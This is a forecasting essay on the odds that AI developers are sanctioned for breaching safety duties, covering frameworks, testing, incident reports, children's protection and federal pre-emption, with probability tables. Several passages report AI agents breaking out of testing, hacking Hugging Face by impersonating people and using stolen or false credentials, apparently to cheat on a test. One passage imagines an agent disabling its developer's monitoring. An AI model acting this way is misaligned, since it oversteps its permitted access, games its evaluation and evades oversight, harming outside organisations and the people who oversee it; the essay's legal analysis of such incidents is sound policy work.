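| Not retaliate against whistleblowers | None close; employment law is a better guide | The employee, in a California court | 5–15% | Most such disputes settle privately | A court orders a developer to reinstate a safety researcher |
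| Test well for dangerous capabilities | "Reasonable" data security | European Commission, under the AI Act | 2–8% | No agreed standard for a good test | A sanction for a test that the developer ran, but ran badly |
| Secure model weights | Protecting stored data from thieves | A state attorney general, under consumer law | 2–8% | Thefts may stay secret | A consumer law penalty after a theft |
| Keep voluntary promises to pause or share research | Keeping to an old privacy policy after changing it | California or Delaware, under charity law | 1–3% | A company can withdraw the promise | A court holds a developer to a pause it has abandoned |

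A sanction can be unlikely because companies will comply with a duty, not only because the duty is symbolic. Publishing a framework is cheap, and anyone can see whether a developer has done it. There is perhaps a 15% chance that a large developer fails to publish for long enough to matter, most likely one that has only just passed the revenue threshold. An attorney general would then have an easy case, with perhaps a 65% chance of winning a sanction. The overall chance of a sanction is therefore about 10%.

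A sanction over testing for dangerous capabilities is about as likely, but for the opposite reason. Some developer will almost certainly run a poor test by the end of 2028, but an authority would have to prove the test was poor, and the chance of a sanction is only about 5%. The duty to test well is therefore much more likely than the duty to publish to become symbolic, even if outsiders learn of a bad test.

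### How to reach a number: following the framework

The record of children's privacy enforcement is a starting point for predicting whether the duty to follow a published framework will be enforced. The adjustments to that record are rough guesses, but stating them makes them easier to dispute.

| Step | Adjustment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the FTC's children's privacy investigations that led to a case | 11 of 80 | 14% |
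| There are few frontier developers, and all are prominent | × 2 | 28% |
| Promises are vague and the evidence is inside the company | × ½ | 14% |
| Some cases will not finish by the end of 2028 | × ⅔ | 9% |
| Authorities open three such investigations | 1 − (1 − 0.09)³ | 25% |

The doubling reflects how closely officials can watch such a small industry. California's Department of Justice is monitoring AI companies' compliance with state law more broadly while it investigates OpenAI, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The halving reflects disputes like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, in which OpenAI and its critics disagreed about what a sentence in the framework meant.

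The probability depends most on the number of investigations. It would be 9% with one investigation and just over 40% with six. One could come from California, where the Attorney General accuses OpenAI of breaking its own internal policies, though the state would have to tie that accusation to the published framework. Others might come from New York, whose act takes effect in January 2027, and from the European Commission. The formula also treats the investigations as independent, although one bad ruling could discourage all of them. A range of 15% to 35% allows for some of this uncertainty.

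*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules because of the July breakout. The changes could help the attorney general enforce the company's promises if the new ones are more specific, or hinder enforcement if there are merely fewer of them.

### Safety claims and children

On 14 October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI in their own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states coordinated the suits, which share lawyers and large passages of text. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims, particularly to parents. They say that ChatGPT promoted or failed to discourage violence and suicide, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged delusions. They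 also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent.

Florida, Texas and California have also sued, which makes eleven states. If each suit had a 20% chance of producing a binding order by the end of 2028, and the suits were independent, the chance of at least one order would be 1 − 0.8¹¹, or 91%. But the suits are not independent. Most make similar arguments and eight have the same lawyers, so a defeat in one state could hurt the others. The chance of at least one order is probably 75% to 85%.

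Timing is the other reason not to go higher. New Mexico won its first penalty against Meta 27 months after suing, and Texas settled with Meta after 29 months. The October suits will be 26 months old at the end of 2028, so few would reach judgment by then if OpenAI fought every one to trial. OpenAI will probably settle some, as Meta did with most states in the summer of 2026.

These suits fit the hypothesis well. The states compare public statements with conduct that users could see, and they can point to victims. The strongest legal claims are again the specific ones. For example, the states object to the 12+ and 13+ age ratings OpenAI gave for its app, which a court can compare with what the chatbot told children. Their objection to OpenAI presenting ChatGPT as generally "trustworthy and reliable" is weaker, because that description is much closer to puffery.

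Harm may matter less than the hypothesis implies, at least when the sanction is modest. The FTC acted against Workado over an exaggerated accuracy figure and against DoNotPay over its "robot lawyer" claim without showing that anyone had been seriously harmed. Harm seems to affect mainly how many authorities get involved and how much money they seek.

Children's protection gets a slightly higher probability of enforcement because it has more enforcement routes and more possible defendants. The FTC has already questioned seven companies about their chatbots, and COPPA lets it seek a penalty for a first violation. Private suits also supply evidence. The day before the eight states sued, a mother and her two children filed a proposed class action over OpenAI's acquisition of children's data. A day later, the advocacy organisation Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel filed four suits for people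 who say OpenAI's products harmed them, adding to a dozen earlier ones.

### Models used only inside the company

In early 2026, a sensible forecast would have put the chance of this duty being enforced below 10%. SB 53 requires a framework to cover internal use, but according to the California Assembly committee's analysis, legislators had removed the requirement that developers publish risk assessments of internal models. An attorney general would therefore have had little evidence to act on. Then OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Hugging Face noticed. Constantin reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days.

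California's case therefore fits two parts of the hypothesis, visible conduct and harm. It does not fit the rest, because much of the case does not depend on anything OpenAI said. According to a summary of the complaint in *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong, the state also argues that the agents themselves acted deceptively by impersonating people and using stolen or false credentials to get into other organisations' systems.

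If a court accepts this argument, a developer could be liable for its agents' deceptions even if it had never made a safety promise. OpenAI will presumably answer that deception requires a misleading statement made in the course of business, and that an experimental program trying to cheat on a test was not doing business with anyone. The older cases concern salespeople and advertisements, so it is hard to predict how a judge would rule.

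Other states are also challenging the precautions themselves. Most of their suits allege that unsafe testing is unfair or unconscionable, and Iowa's has a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. But in most of these suits, the victims are ChatGPT's users, because OpenAI allegedly hid from them what the incidents implied about its models. California treats the owners of the hacked systems and the wider public as the victims. Its approach could benefit a company that has never used ChatGPT, though the state's lawyers have fewer precedents for it.

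Regulators are therefore asking courts to judge precautions more often than the privacy record would suggest, though they may not get a judgment. The states' demands range from disclosing incidents to stopping the evaluation or development of new models until third parties have verified the safeguards. A settlement is likely to be closer to disclosure, with an outside assessor checking the safeguards OpenAI has already announced.

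Such a settlement would count as a binding order, but the assessor, rather than the attorney general or a judge, would decide whether OpenAI's containment was adequate. Federal officials are also relying on outsiders. The White House's task force on advanced AI has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). If hiring an assessor becomes the normal remedy, the hypothesis will need amending to say that regulators still seldom judge precautions themselves but more often make companies pay someone else to do it.

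The range of 35% to 55% assumes that California and OpenAI are more likely to settle than to litigate to a final judgment. It is still close to even odds because a judge could reject the state's main arguments, or the case could last beyond 2028.

### Incident reports

It is easy to prove that a report was late, but very few AI incidents trigger a duty to report under American law. Even the attack on Hugging Face did not trigger one, according to California's emergency services office.

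A first sanction is more likely in Europe, because the Code of Practice covers serious cybersecurity breaches even when nobody is hurt. But the Commission prefers dialogue to fines, and the AI Act may not apply to unreleased models.

California may fix the gap in its law with AB 1, a bill introduced on 7 December that would require losses of control to be reported within 24 hours. If it passed in 2027 and took effect in January 2028, the state would have one year to discover a late report, investigate and win a sanction. The upper end of the 10% to 30% range depends largely on this bill or a similar one.

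The effect of any amendment will depend heavily on its wording. OpenAI's own proposal covers only conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That would have included the attack on Hugging Face, but probably not an agent that disabled OpenAI's own monitoring without touching anyone else's systems. Officials may most need to hear about that kind of incident, because no outside victim will report it.

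### Whistleblowers, model weights and promises to pause

SB 53's penalty clause does not cover retaliation against whistleblowers. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* lists four breaches: failing to publish or send a required document, making a prohibited false statement, failing to report an incident and failing to follow the framework. An employee can sue over retaliation, but Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) notes that under SB 53 they can win only an injunction and legal fees. Someone who wants compensation for a lost career would have to use California's older whistleblower law, and would probably settle privately before a court ruled.

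The hypothesis predicts almost no enforcement for model weight security, because developers keep their precautions secret. A theft would be a harm, but the company might not notice it or might report it only to intelligence agencies. The strongest consumer law case would need a publicly known theft and a specific security promise that the company had broken. The agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems does give investigators a reason to ask how well the company protects everything else.

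Charity law is the one serious legal route for enforcing voluntary promises to pause, and it mostly applies to OpenAI because no other leading developer answers to a charity regulator in quite the same way. In September 2025, while OpenAI was still seeking approval to restructure, the attorneys general of California and Delaware wrote to its board about the deaths of young people who had used chatbots. They said that OpenAI's charitable mission required it to deploy AI safely, and that this "will be required and enforced by our respective offices" (MLex, 2025).

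Yet when Bonta sued 14 months later, he relied on consumer and nuisance law, even though he named OpenAI's charitable foundation as a defendant. Charity law may still help him in negotiations, but it looks like a weak way to enforce a particular promise, because directors can usually defend a change of plan as their own interpretation of the mission.

States can still use a broken promise against a company. The eight states cite OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge of computing power for safety research as part of a false appearance of safety. They don't have to prove that the pledge was binding, because they are using it as evidence about the company's other claims.

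### How other predictions compare

In November 2025 the advocacy group ARI warned that California might enforce SB 53 only in "fairly egregious cases". A year later, that looks slightly optimistic, because the attorney general has since filed a complaint in an egregious case, and its caption cites older laws instead of SB 53.

John Bailey is more hopeful in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), arguing that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a fast-changing technology and that it holds developers to their safety commitments. A 25% chance of a sanction in two years suggests fairly weak legal pressure. But developers may follow their frameworks without being sued because they worry about employees, customers or the next law, and counting sanctions would miss this voluntary compliance.

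The LessWrong user Garrett Baker predicted that California's suit would move too slowly to have any effect unless the state asked for a preliminary injunction. Baker is probably right that a final order will come too late for the models OpenAI is training now. But the suit could have some effect earlier, because discovery may reveal internal records in 2027 that other developers' lawyers will read.

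In 2023, the law firm Kelley Drye expected that the FTC would probably find ways to enforce the White House pledges. More than three years later, the FTC has not brought a case over them. The firm also noted that state authorities have similar powers, and that point has held up much better. None of these writers gave a probability or a date, so it will be hard to say who was right.

### Where federal pre-emption stands

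As of early December 2026, no federal law displaces SB 53 or the similar acts in New York and Illinois. The Trump administration has wanted one for a year. In Executive Order 14365, from December 2025, it directed two White House advisers to recommend legislation that would set a federal framework and pre-empt state AI laws, according to the law firm Steptoe. The FTC's July argument that some state AI rules conflict with federal law supports that goal but does not itself pre-empt any state law.

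Congress, by contrast, has moved away from pre-empting state AI laws. In June, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan proposed a draft that would have pre-empted them for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July, they were among the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, which would have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Hashim and colleagues report that neither Trahan's later revision of that bill nor the two other serious frontier AI bills would pre-empt stronger state laws, and they call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

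None of these bills is close to becoming law. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. Smith (2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*) expects the patchwork of state AI laws to survive the election but thinks a federal standard is possible.

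The administration could also act against state AI laws without Congress. EPIC, a privacy group that has contested every federal pre-emption move since December 2025, argues that no president or agency can erase these laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). EPIC is right that an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, but federal lawyers can ask a court to strike one down, and a developer can use the FTC's argument as a defence. Either could delay a state's first case by a year or more.

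There is perhaps a 10% to 15% chance that Congress will override the main duties of SB 53 by the end of 2028. A Democratic Congress would want strict federal rules in return, and President Trump would have to sign them.

### Three events that would change the forecast

The table below shows how three events, each assumed to happen by mid-2027, would change the midpoint of each range. In the pre-emption column, Congress overrides the state frontier AI acts but not general consumer law. In the next column, a court rejects all of California's main claims against OpenAI. In the disaster column, a frontier model helps to cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

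| Duty | Midpoint | Pre-emption | California loses | Disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect children who use chatbots | 85% | 85% | 85% | 90% |
| Make truthful safety claims | 80% | 75% | 75% | 90% |
| Safeguard internal models | 45% | 40% | 15% | 70% |
| Follow the framework | 25% | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| Report incidents on time | 20% | 15% | 20% | 45% |
| Test well for dangerous capabilities | 5% | 3% | 3% | 20% |

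Pre-emption of this kind would most weaken the duty to follow a framework, since SB 53 and its counterparts are the main laws that create it. The European Commission could still enforce the AI Act, and a company that broke its framework could still face a deception claim. The safety and children's cases would hardly change because they rely on general consumer law. A broader federal law that also stopped states from applying consumer law to AI models would weaken those cases much more. It would leave the FTC as the main American enforcer, and the chance of an order about safety claims might fall to around 40%.

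A defeat for California would mostly affect internal models. The other states' suits concern ChatGPT's users and rest on different statutes, so a California judge's view of the rights of hacked companies would not bind them. If the judge found only that OpenAI's statements were too vague, other states could look for more specific statements. If the judge found that the legislature had meant SB 53 to be the only law on frontier testing, California's attorney general would have to sue under SB 53, which has a maximum penalty of $1 million.

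A disaster would raise every estimate, because it would supply the victims and publicity that most AI safety breaches lack. Investigators would obtain the developer's test records and compare them with its framework. They would also have a reason to ask whether the tests were any good, which regulators have mostly avoided asking. The estimate for poor testing still rises only to 20%, because large cases take years and prosecutors would probably prefer to bring a case over a false statement, which is easier to prove. The government would most likely respond first with emergency powers, as it did against Anthropic in June 2026.
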